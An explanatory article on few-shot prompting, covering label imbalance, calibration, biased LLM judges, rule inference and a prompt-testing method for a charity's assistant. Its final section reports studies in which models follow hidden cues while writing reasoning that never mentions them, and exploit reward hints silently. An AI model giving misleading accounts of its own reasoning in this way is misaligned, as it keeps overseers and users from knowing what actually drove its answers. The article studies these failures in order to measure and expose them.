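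Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a mechanism that counteracts recency bias in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models sorted sentences using mostly invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". About ninety attention heads find examples of the same class as the query and copy their labels. About two dozen others, which Gao and Gao call brakes, reduce the model's preference for whichever label came last. Switching off the brakes nearly tripled the model's average preference for the right label, but it also left the model biased towards the most recent one. Any recency bias in such a model's answers may therefore be what remains after this correction.

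### When a label dominates or is missing

A set of examples is most unbalanced when every example has the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that were all labeled "cat", then asked them to classify descriptions of dogs, such as "barks, fetches sticks". Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right with seven "cat" examples and one "dog", but none when all eight were "cat".

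Placing one corrective example just before the query raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while placing it at the start of the prompt had no effect. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example of a different class. However, accuracy was measured only on descriptions of dogs, so a model that always answered "dog" would also score 100%. Anyone using this fix should check that the model still recognises cats.

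Leaving a label out of the examples can also suggest that it isn't an allowed answer. In a version with four animals, leaving "dog" out of the sample labels made the model between 1.6 and 9.4 times less likely to answer "dog" than with balanced examples. When the sample labels were five nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account because varied nonsense fits no coherent concept, but "answer with one of these five words" is a coherent concept that explains the examples well.

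Liu also objects that the middle layers of a small Llama model contained the right answer before later layers replaced it. This is evidence about how the model computes its answer, but a Bayesian description of its final output doesn't require every layer to match that output.

Chat formatting reduced the problem in one post-trained Llama model, but the gap between balanced and one-label examples was still 18 points. One-label sets can easily arise by accident when similarity search returns only examples with the same label.

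### Contextual calibration

If examples push a model towards one label whatever the query is, a developer can measure the push and remove it. Zhao and colleagues call this contextual calibration. It keeps the examples as they are and replaces the query with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". The model should have no reason to prefer any label for this input, so any preference it shows is an estimate of its bias. The corrected probability of label y is

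q(y) = [p(y | query) / p(y | empty input)] / Z

where Z is the sum of these ratios over all labels, so that the corrected probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the empty input a 70% chance of being positive and gives a real review a 60% chance.

| Step | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Real review, uncorrected | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Uncorrected divided by empty | 0.857 | 1.333 |
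| Divided by their sum, 2.190 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the answer from positive to negative because the model was biased toward positive answers and gave the review a lower probability of being positive than it gave an empty line. With two labels, the correction raises the threshold for a positive answer from 50% to 70%. This is equivalent to subtracting the same amount from the log odds of a positive answer for every query.

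To calibrate the models, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs: "N/A", a mask symbol and a blank. With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on sorting news by topic from 61.0% to 85.9%. It also raised the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. Calibration made little difference where accuracy was already high. With eight examples, the largest model scored 95.6% on film reviews before calibration and 95.3% after.

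Calibration fails when the empty input is a poor measure of the bias. Zhang and colleagues reported that it lowered GPT-2's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 87.5% to 76.3%. The choice of empty input also affects accuracy. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on film reviews, calibrating with "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while calibrating with "the man." raised it to 79.4%.

An empty input also can't reveal a bias that depends on the words in real queries. If a model associates the vocabulary of housing disputes with "urgent", "N/A" won't trigger the association. Schoch and Ji describe a version that uses random words from the task's own texts instead. Another version, batch calibration, divides by the model's average probabilities over a batch of real queries. This can cause errors when the batch really is unbalanced. If the average is 82% routine, a message with an 80% chance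 of being routine will be labeled urgent.

Even a good estimate of the bias can't correct an effect that isn't a constant shift. In the cat-and-dog task, calibration left a gap of 40 points between one-label and balanced examples. The original method also needs the model's probability for each label, and according to *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), it mostly suits labels that are few and short. If a developer retrieves new examples for every query, they have to measure the bias again each time, extra work that *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) tries to avoid.

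### AI judges that inherit a lean

Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and they may show this judge a few sample verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of those verdicts changes the grades. A 7-billion-parameter video model answered questions about short clips, and the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference answer. Its verdict was whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability.

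The researchers drew five sets of four examples. Each example had a question, a reference answer, a generated answer and a Yes or No verdict. Set S2 had one Yes and three Nos, S3 had three Yeses and one No, and S4 and S5 had two of each. They left S1 out of this comparison because they had drawn it for a pilot, before they controlled the balance of verdicts.

The video model saw the same examples as the judge, so a change in the judge's verdicts could have come from a change in the answers. To rule this out, Ahmad and colleagues used 200 questions from each of two datasets, all of which the video model answered identically, byte for byte, across prompts. Any change in the verdicts therefore had to come from the judge. Two people who didn't know the judge's verdicts also graded every answer, and another AI model settled their disagreements.

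| Set | Yes verdicts | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| S4 | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| S5 | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| S3 | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human consensus | – | 56.5% | – | 63.5% | – |

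With S3, the judge accepted far more answers than people did, and nearly all the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers. S2 leaned the opposite way but had almost no effect. On the full test sets, S3 raised the video model's apparent accuracy by 26.8 points on NExT-QA and 15.6 on MSVD-QA, compared with the average for the other three example sets.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards acceptance. Examples that favour Yes would add to this bias and turn many borderline rejections into acceptances, whereas examples that favour No would first have to cancel it and so would change little. They present this as an interpretation, because they didn't record the probabilities that show how close each verdict was. It also fits poorly with their finding that the judge accepted about as many answers as people did when its examples were balanced. For equal pushes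 towards Yes and No to have such unequal effects, many answers must have been just short of acceptance and few just past it. The missing probabilities would show whether that was so.

The evidence for the asymmetry is also thin, because each direction comes from one set of examples. S3 had a different mix of question types from the others, though Ahmad and colleagues doubt that this explains the jump, since accuracy varied by only about 9 points between types. In a separate test with a single example, sets with a Yes verdict also gave higher scores than sets with a No, by 5.1 and 7.4 points. But each set appeared in only one order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the balance of verdicts from the effect of the last verdict.

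They propose balancing the sample verdicts and averaging the results over at least four sets of examples. Averaging matters because one lucky set can make a prompt look much better than it is. With one particular example, the score on NExT-QA was 16.1 points higher than with no examples, but the average gain over five such examples was 5.9 points and not statistically significant. They also recommend contextual calibration but didn't test it. Balancing removes the inflation but doesn't make the judge reliable, since its agreement with people on individual answers was only fair even with balanced examples. It is still an easy precaution, and especially useful because people tend to pick good answers as examples.

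### Examples that hide a minority

Zamanifard, Goudarzi and Robb (2026), in *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student-AI Dialogues*, tested a case where the examples reflected a real imbalance. They asked two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to infer the learning preferences of 153 students from conversations with a chatbot. The reference labels came from a questionnaire, which classed 114 students as Sensing, meaning they prefer concrete facts, and 39 as Intuitive. Each few-shot prompt had 60 random examples, with roughly the same proportions of the two classes as among the students. The table shows how many students in each class the models identified.

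| Class | Students | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 60 examples | Gemini, no examples | Gemini, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 114 | 96 | 112 | 107 | 108 |
| Intuitive | 39 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Sequential | 98 | 90 | 83 | 92 | 82 |
| Global | 55 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Active | 80 | 23 | 55 | 78 | 73 |
| Reflective | 73 | 65 | 30 | 3 | 9 |

With examples, GPT-4o identified no Intuitive students, yet its accuracy on this pair of classes rose from 70% to 73%. Labelling every student Sensing would have been 74.5% accurate. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have thought the examples helped.

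Zamanifard and colleagues conclude that examples often strengthened a preference for the dominant class. Their counts show this clearly only for GPT-4o on Sensing and Intuitive. On Sequential and Global, GPT-4o got worse at identifying both classes, while Gemini identified more of the minority class. On Active and Reflective, where the classes were nearly equal in size, GPT-4o's preference reversed. The study had no condition with balanced examples, so it can't show that the imbalance caused any of these changes.

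A less worrying explanation for the missing Intuitive students is that GPT-4o may have made reasonable use of the base rate in its examples. If a short conversation reveals almost nothing about a student's preference, the best guess for every student is the majority class. GPT-4o would still be useless for finding Intuitive students.

### Is balancing always right?

Balanced examples tend to help with rare classes. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues compared random examples with sets that contained every class equally often. One task was to identify the emotion in tweets, 9% of which expressed optimism. For that class, balancing raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.568 to 0.618 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.619 to 0.628 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. But balance doesn't always improve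 results. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2 did better on Amazon reviews with four positive examples (87.8%) than with two positive and two negative (83.3%).

An unbalanced set of examples can also accurately reflect how often each label occurs. Suppose one in twenty of the charity's messages is urgent, and a new message has wording that is eight times as common in urgent messages as in routine ones. A model that infers from balanced examples that half of all messages are urgent would put the chance that this one is urgent at 89%. With the true base rate, the odds are 8 to 19, a chance of about 30%. The balanced prompt would therefore raise many false alarms.

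The charity might accept those false alarms, because missing a gas leak is much worse than reading a routine message early. But it is better to decide openly how to weigh those errors than to leave that to the mix of examples. Four examples can't represent a rate of one in twenty anyway. It is more practical to show what each class looks like with balanced examples and supply the base rate separately. If the model's probabilities are available, the charity can calibrate them, multiply each by the real frequency of its label, and rescale the results to sum to one. In the earlier film review example, the corrected probabilities were 0.39 and 0.61. If 80% of real reviews were positive, they would become 0.72 and 0.28. The charity could also state the base rate in the prompt, but it would have to test whether the model uses it properly.

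The order of examples usually carries no useful information, because the last example is rarely more representative than the first. A developer can therefore shuffle the examples several times and average the results. But when the examples are past cases in date order, the order can matter because later answers may reflect a newer policy.

Most of this evidence comes from classification, but similar effects could occur in written replies. If the tenants' assistant has four examples that include a referral, followed by the "sublet" example, which doesn't, the model may leave out referrals that tenants with legal disputes need. The charity can test for this by moving the "sublet" example to the middle and asking the same questions again.

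## Which rule a model infers when the examples fit several

The four original answers in the prompt for the tenants' assistant are all between 25 and 32 words long, so they are also under 40 words and under 100. All three limits fit every example, but they allow answers of very different lengths to the next tenant.

A rule h fits a set of examples if h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example i. Two rules can fit the same examples but give different answers to the query. Suppose someone shows that 2, 8, 16 and 64 belong to a hidden set of whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each of the other 96 numbers could be in the set or out of it, so about 8 × 10²⁸ sets fit. Which one the model infers therefore depends on its own preferences, including its prior and its assumptions about how someone picked the examples.

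### The size principle

Cognitive scientists study this problem with the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum devised in the 1990s. A player sees a few numbers produced by a computer program and judges which others it would produce. After seeing 2, 8, 16 and 64, most people expect 32 and not 12, although "powers of two" and "even numbers" both fit the examples.

The size principle explains this preference. If the program picks at random from the numbers that satisfy its rule, n examples X have the probability

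p(X|h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

where |h| is how many numbers satisfy rule h. If any example breaks the rule, the probability is zero. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so each example favours powers of two by a factor of 50/6.

| Examples | Odds of "powers of two" against "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 2, 8 | 69 to 1 |
| 2, 8, 16 | 579 to 1 |
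| 2, 8, 16, 64 | about 4,800 to 1 |

These odds assume that both rules were equally likely before the examples were seen. If "even numbers" was 100 times as likely, the final odds are 48 to 1 in favour of powers of two. The prior also has to exclude rules that are too narrow. "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" has only four members, so the examples favour it over powers of two by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. People ignore the narrower rule because hardly anyone would write such a program.

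*Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) reports support for the principle in varied datasets on human judgement. The principle also correctly predicts that people apply a new word more narrowly after three examples than after one.

### How someone picked the examples

The calculation depends on the examples being drawn from the rule's own instances, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) call strong sampling in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. In weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the rule and then labels them. If a person draws numbers from 1 to 100 out of a hat and gets 2, 8, 16 and 64, the draw was equally likely under either rule, so learning that all four numbers fit does not favour powers of two.

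A helpful teacher avoids examples that would mislead. Suppose "powers of two" and "even numbers" are the only candidates and start out equally likely. The teacher picks each number with a probability proportional to how strongly a learner who assumes random draws would believe the right rule after seeing it. A teacher of powers of two picks 8 one time in six. A teacher of even numbers picks it only 0.24% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw, because 8 suggests the wrong rule. An 8 chosen by a teacher therefore favours powers of two by 69 to 1, compared with 8.3 to 1 for a single random draw and 69 to 1 for two random draws that are both powers of two.

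*Sampling assumptions*, an online chapter, describes an experiment in which people saw points inside a hidden rectangle and drew their best guess at its boundary. Some knew that a teacher had chosen the points, while others were told that no teacher had. Points in opposite corners are the most useful to show, but only a learner who knows that someone chose them can safely draw the boundary right around them. Ouyang and Frank (2017) note in *Pedagogical learning* that chosen examples work best when learners know they were chosen.

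Few-shot prompts contain examples of all these kinds. The charity's employee wrote the sample answers to show what an answer should be like, so their shared features are good evidence of a rule. The messages in the urgent-or-routine task came from tenants, and the employee only added the labels. If all the urgent ones happen to be about heating, this is weak evidence that only heating can be urgent. When similarity search picks the examples, they are all about boilers because the query is about a boiler. Posts collected from a forum may share a feature because the community removes posts that lack it.

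A model that treated all these sets alike would draw the wrong conclusion from some of them. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether models make such distinctions. Two players each had to find the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player's picture was harder but had the same answer. After guessing, the second player saw a number from the first player, described either as advice or as an answer the second player had spied on, and could then change the guess.

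GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each playing both roles, moved further towards the number when they had "spied" on it than when it was given as advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players' rewards depended on cooperation. These models therefore took account of why they were seeing a piece of information. However, the experiment used single answers rather than examples of a rule, and advice counted for less because the adviser might have wanted to mislead. A helpful teacher's deliberate choice should count for more. A direct test would show a model 2, 8, 16 and 64 twice, described once as a teacher's choice and once as randomly drawn numbers that happened to fit the rule, and compare how often it accepts 12.

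### Language models in the number game

In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave the number game to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The prompt said that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether it would also produce another. They checked whether each model's answers matched the narrowest of 33 candidate rules, and whether the match improved with more examples. They also made a version with cities, in which Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of cities in Europe or in the northern hemisphere.

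With this plain prompt, the models showed little sign of the size principle. Llama 3 8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved only slightly when given three or four numbers. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on direct questions such as whether 2 is even, so missing knowledge doesn't explain this result.

The researchers then listed the properties of each number in the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. GPT-4o now preferred the narrowest rule about as strongly as people did. Given 93, 43, 83 and 53, it favoured "ends in 3" over "odd", in line with the size principle, which favours "ends in 3" by 625 to 1. The other models improved less consistently. The list made the task easier because it included the properties the researchers used to score the answers. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-4o could weigh candidate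 rules but often failed to generate them.

o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, made the opposite mistake. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that it hardly generalised at all from one number. Shown 15, people also accepted nearby numbers and other multiples of five, but o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. With four examples, its answers were about as close to those of a Bayesian model as people's were.

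Bazigaran and Sohn then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which mattered. They measured the mismatch on a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Mismatch with people | Mismatch with o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Without a prior, using only the likeliest rule | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version without a prior chooses whichever rule makes the examples most probable, which after a single 15 is "15 and nothing else". This version resembled o1-mini most, and the version without the size principle resembled it least. The version without the size principle fitted people best, and the version without a prior fitted them worst. Because removing the size principle slightly improved on the standard version's fit to people, the principle describes their judgements only roughly.

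All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In the tenants' assistant, a model that infers too broad a rule might ignore how short the sample answers are, while one that infers too narrow a rule might treat a single short answer as a strict limit.

### When two features predict the label equally well

In the number game, some rules contain others. A classification prompt can also be ambiguous because two unrelated features match the same labels. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave prompts of this kind to two versions of GPT-3. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. The labels could stand for the sentiment or the subject, and nothing in the prompt showed which.

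Tests on 1,200 reviews where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, showed which feature the model used. Both versions of the model strongly preferred sentiment to most other features, including length, capital letters and the final punctuation mark. On toxic and harmless comments, neither version showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the group the comment mentioned.

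Si and colleagues then tried four ways to make the model use the other feature. They stated it in an instruction, replaced the labels 1 and 0 with words such as "short" and "long", added an explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with ones in which the features disagreed and the label followed the intended feature. The table shows how often text-davinci-002, the instruction-tuned version, still answered by sentiment.

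| Intended feature | Ambiguous examples only | Instruction | Disambiguating examples | Meaningful labels | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 92.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 26.4% |
| Length | 98.6% | 81.1% | 76.1% | 27.7% | 42.6% |
| Words in capitals | 98.4% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 87.2% | 56.0% |
| Final punctuation | 99.1% | 85.4% | 98.0% | 96.6% | 50.5% |

An instruction or a few disambiguating examples easily switched the model from sentiment to subject, but neither worked well for punctuation. Even when eight of the 16 examples contradicted the sentiment rule, the model followed it 98.0% of the time. Explaining after every example that the review ended with an exclamation mark or a period only got the model to follow the punctuation rule about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

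This may have happened because the model hardly treated punctuation as a possible rule, just as GPT-4o seemed to miss candidate rules in the number game. A strong prior is a less likely explanation, since it would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh eight contradictions. Si and colleagues found that it was generally hard to get models to use features unrelated to a text's meaning.

Instruction tuning also changed which rule the model inferred by default. In one task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On test cases where the features disagreed, the older version, which had no instruction tuning, followed the intended task in 32% of its answers and otherwise used shallow features, such as shared words. Text-davinci-002 followed the intended task in 66%. Instructions in the prompt made almost no difference to the older version but often helped text-davinci-002.

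### Models can use a rule without stating it correctly

Si and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2023. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026) removed the ambiguity and tested whether models could then state the rule. Each example had a yes-or-no label and seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. A rule might require one attribute to be high and another to be low or medium. Other rules required any one of several conditions to hold, or at least a certain number of them. No rule used more than four attributes. The researchers gave each model 100 or 200 examples and checked that only one rule of the permitted kind fitted them all.

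The researchers tested four post-trained models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025. When the models labelled new cases directly, they were right 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of rule. When the models stated the rule and the researchers applied it to the same cases, accuracy was only 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. The stated rules mislabelled 32% to 39% of the cases that the models had labelled correctly.

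No model named exactly the right attributes. On average, the models named between 6.6 and 7.5 attributes, which was nearly all of them. Some of the extra conditions were harmless because they allowed low, medium and high, and so excluded nothing. But most of the stated rules were wrong in ways that mattered. The models also tended to allow too many levels of an attribute or require too many conditions at once.

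Hints about one part of the rule rarely led the models to infer the rest correctly. When every condition had to hold, telling the models which attributes mattered raised the share of correct rules from at most 6% to between 19% and 84%. For the other kinds of rule, the share stayed at zero. Also giving the models the permitted levels worked much better, but left little to infer. When the hint included one wrong level for each attribute, the models often accepted it, even though they could have found the mistake by checking the examples.

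Asking models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, but training did. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to state rules and to label new cases. The share of rules it stated correctly rose from 0% to 97%, and its accuracy on new cases rose from 64% to 98%. When they trained it only to state rules, its accuracy on new cases fell to 50%. The two skills can therefore develop separately.

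Asking a model what it learned from a prompt isn't a reliable way to check the prompt. The tenants' assistant might reply that answers should be polite and short, and should end with a referral. That would accurately list what the examples have in common, but it wouldn't show which of these features affect the assistant's answers.

### Training with the rule stated or hidden

How much a model learns from examples also depends on whether its training required it to use them. *Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that handle both images and text. Given examples and an instruction that described the task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.3% on two tasks. When a general instruction to look at the examples replaced the description, it scored 44.8%.

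The researchers built a training set of 23,578 puzzles, each with one to five pictures and their answers, followed by a new picture. The answer might depend, for instance, on how many sides a shape has. They trained one copy of the model on the puzzles without stating the rule, and another with the rule stated. They then tested both on other tasks where only the examples showed the rule. To measure how much each copy relied on the examples, they shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the pictures.

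| Training | Two examples | Two, shuffled | Four examples | Four, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 38.2% | 66.6% | 35.7% |
| Rule stated | 69.6% | 43.3% | 78.9% | 36.1% |
| Rule hidden | 74.5% | 38.8% | 88.6% | 36.3% |

With four examples, shuffling lowered the score of the model trained on hidden rules by 52.3 points and that of the model trained on stated rules by 42.8. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that a model trained with stated rules relies less on the examples. The model trained with stated rules still relied on them more than the untrained model, which lost 30.9 points. All three models fell to about 36%, so the losses differ mostly because the models scored differently with correct examples. Attention measurements provide separate evidence for the conclusion. In the middle and later layers, the model trained with stated rules directed a smaller share of its attention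 to the example pictures than even the untrained model did.

Ordinary instruction tuning also tends to state the task, so it might teach text models to look for an instruction first. This experiment can't establish that, because it used image puzzles and compared training on only one fairly small model. But it is another reason not to assume a model has noticed a pattern just because the examples contain it.

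### Testing one feature of the tenants' assistant

A model's own account of its rule is unreliable, so the charity should test what the assistant does. The simplest method is to change one feature of the examples, keep everything else the same, and compare the outputs. The charity could use this method to check whether its four original examples make the assistant add referrals that nobody needs.

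The charity first writes a second version of the prompt with no referrals in its four answers. Deleting the referrals would also make the answers shorter, so it replaces each one with other advice of the same length. In the boiler example, "so please speak to a housing lawyer first" becomes "so keep paying while the landlord arranges repairs", which is also eight words long. The questions, the order and the polite openings stay the same.

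The test questions have to be ones for which the possible rules require different answers. "Always refer" and "refer when there is a legal risk" both require a referral if a landlord threatens eviction, but only "always refer" requires one for a question about the meaning of "sublet" or "joint tenancy". The charity collects 100 questions for which the rules differ and puts each to the assistant with both versions of the prompt. Someone who doesn't know which version produced an answer marks whether it contains a referral.

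Suppose 40 of the 100 answers contain a referral with the original examples and 12 with the edited ones. The difference is 28 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, its standard error is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) ≈ 0.059

or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 16 to 40 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

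Because both versions answered the same questions, the charity can estimate the effect more precisely by comparing the answers in pairs. If 30 answers lost their referral after the edit and two gained one, the standard error is √(32 − 28²/100) / 100, or about 5 points. Detecting smaller effects takes more questions. If the answers were treated as independent, the charity would need nearly nine times as many questions to get the standard error down to 2 points.

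The 12 referrals that remain after the edit probably come from the model's own habits or the questions themselves, and the other 28 are the net effect of the examples. The assistant hasn't fully adopted "always refer", since 60 of its answers to simple questions had no referral even with the original prompt. It may be uncertain between the two rules, or it may apply a third, such as referring whenever a question mentions a contract. Sorting the 40 questions by subject would help distinguish these possibilities.

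The edit could have changed more than the referrals. "Keep paying" is firmer than "please speak to a housing lawyer", and the firmer tone might make referrals less likely. As a control, the charity can write a third version that keeps the referrals but words them differently. If that version also produces far fewer than 40 referrals, the wording matters as well. The charity should also repeat the comparison with other sets of examples.

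The same test works for length, politeness or a meaningless marker beside the answers. It measures how a feature affects the assistant but doesn't show whether the employee intended it, so the charity still has to decide which effects it wants. If it doesn't want referrals in simple answers, it can add the "sublet" example or write an instruction, then ask the same 100 questions again. Retesting is useful because the change may not work. Eight clear counterexamples barely changed how text-davinci-002 used punctuation.

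## Cues that models follow without mentioning them

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text comes before the answer, it might be a better record of how the examples affected the model than a rule the model states when asked. Testing this requires measuring separately whether a cue in the prompt changed the answer and whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

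In the usual design, a model answers each question twice, once without a cue and once with a cue that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one. If the answer switches to that option, the cue probably caused the change. Researchers then calculate

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

### Always A, black squares and wrong labels

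In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in each sample question so that the right answer was always A. Every example was still correct, and the prompt never mentioned the pattern. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pattern steered models towards A even when A was wrong, and that the models wrote reasoning that defended A without mentioning the pattern. GPT-3's majority-label bias would lead us to expect the choice of A, but not the misleading explanations.

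Chua and colleagues built tests for nine such biases, three of which use examples. The table shows how much more often GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it.

| Cue | How it works | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Black squares | A square marks the right option in every example and a wrong option in the query | 52 points |
| Wrong label | The query's own question appears among the examples with a wrong answer, and the prompt warns that labels may be wrong | 36 points |
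| Hindsight | The examples are bets in which the sensible choice also paid off, but in the query it did not | 34 points |

The researchers also read 1,040 responses that followed a cue. The original model's reasoning mentioned a user's suggested answer in 4% of cases and a supplied argument in another 4%, but it never mentioned a cue in the examples. The 1,040 responses were spread across three versions of the model and many combinations of cue and dataset, so the sample for any one cue was small and could have missed mentions that occur only a few percent of the time.

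A model has some reason to follow the squares. A square placed at random among four options would mark the right one in four examples in a row only once in 256 times. By the Bayesian account, a model given these examples should treat the square as marking the answer, and nothing in the prompt shows that the rule fails for the query. But the model's explanation is misleading, because someone who reads a plausible argument about economics can't tell that a square decided the answer.

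### Reasoning models acknowledge more

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, mention cues more often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three early reasoning models with seven ordinary models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. A judge model counted an acknowledgement only if the reasoning described how the cue affected the answer, so repeating the cue was not enough. The first three models in the table are the reasoning models.

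| Model | Squares: switched | Squares: acknowledged | Wrong label: switched | Wrong label: acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.9% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6% | 35.0% | 21.8% | 48.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.8% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5% | 3.1% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 1.1% | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.4% | 0.8% | 15.2% | 0.0% |

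Replacing the cue with a neutral phrase switched only 1% to 4% of answers, so the cues had a real effect on all of these models. In one response, the Gemini reasoning model calculated that A was correct, then chose the marked option because the examples followed that format.

A model that acknowledges a cue more often can still have almost as many hidden effects. Multiplying the share of switched answers by the share of those switches without an acknowledgement gives the proportion of questions on which the squares changed the answer silently. This was about 14% for the Gemini reasoning model, which acknowledged the squares 35% of the time, and 15% for GPT-4o, which acknowledged them 1% of the time. Gemini switched answers more often, which offset most of the effect of its higher acknowledgement rate.

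Acknowledgements can also be wrong. When DeepSeek-R1 attributed its answer to the wrong label, it had switched answers in only 37% of cases and would have given the same answer anyway in the rest. When it attributed its answer to the black squares, it had switched in 68% of cases.

Chua and Evans suspect that ordinary post-training discourages models from acknowledging cues. That training often uses a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the reasoning, whereas DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers. To test this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that reached the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. GPT-4o usually preferred the response that didn't mention it. This evidence is indirect, because they used GPT-4o in place of reward models that the companies haven't released. Asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors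 in their reasoning didn't make them acknowledge cues significantly more often.

Later in 2025, Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which used six kinds of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists them as an expert's opinion, the model's supposed earlier answer, a visual pattern, metadata containing the answer, a hint about the grading system, and information from unauthorised access. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models acknowledged direct suggestions more often than metadata, according to *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025). Of the six kinds, only the visual pattern resembles the black squares, so the overall rates are a poor guide to cues in examples. Anthropic also used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, and the models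 mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 newer or updated open-weight reasoning models and found much higher rates of acknowledgement. Across 10,276 switched answers, the average was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged information from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. The rate depended little on model size. *Unspoken Hints* (2025), another test of this kind, found that models often used a bare answer without mentioning it but were more likely to mention a hint written as an equation.

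These newer figures don't necessarily mean that models have become more open about the cues they follow. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and DeepSeek may have updated the model. The choice of judge alone can change a result substantially. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9% of responses as acknowledging it, while a combination of keyword searches and three other judges classified 97.3% that way. Young's visual pattern didn't involve examples and only moved the hinted option to position A.

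In a rough keyword count, models also mentioned the hint more often in their reasoning (about 87.5% of cases) than in their final answers (about 28.6%). For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the reason, a tenant who sees only the assistant's reply would miss most acknowledgements, even if the charity could find them in its logs.

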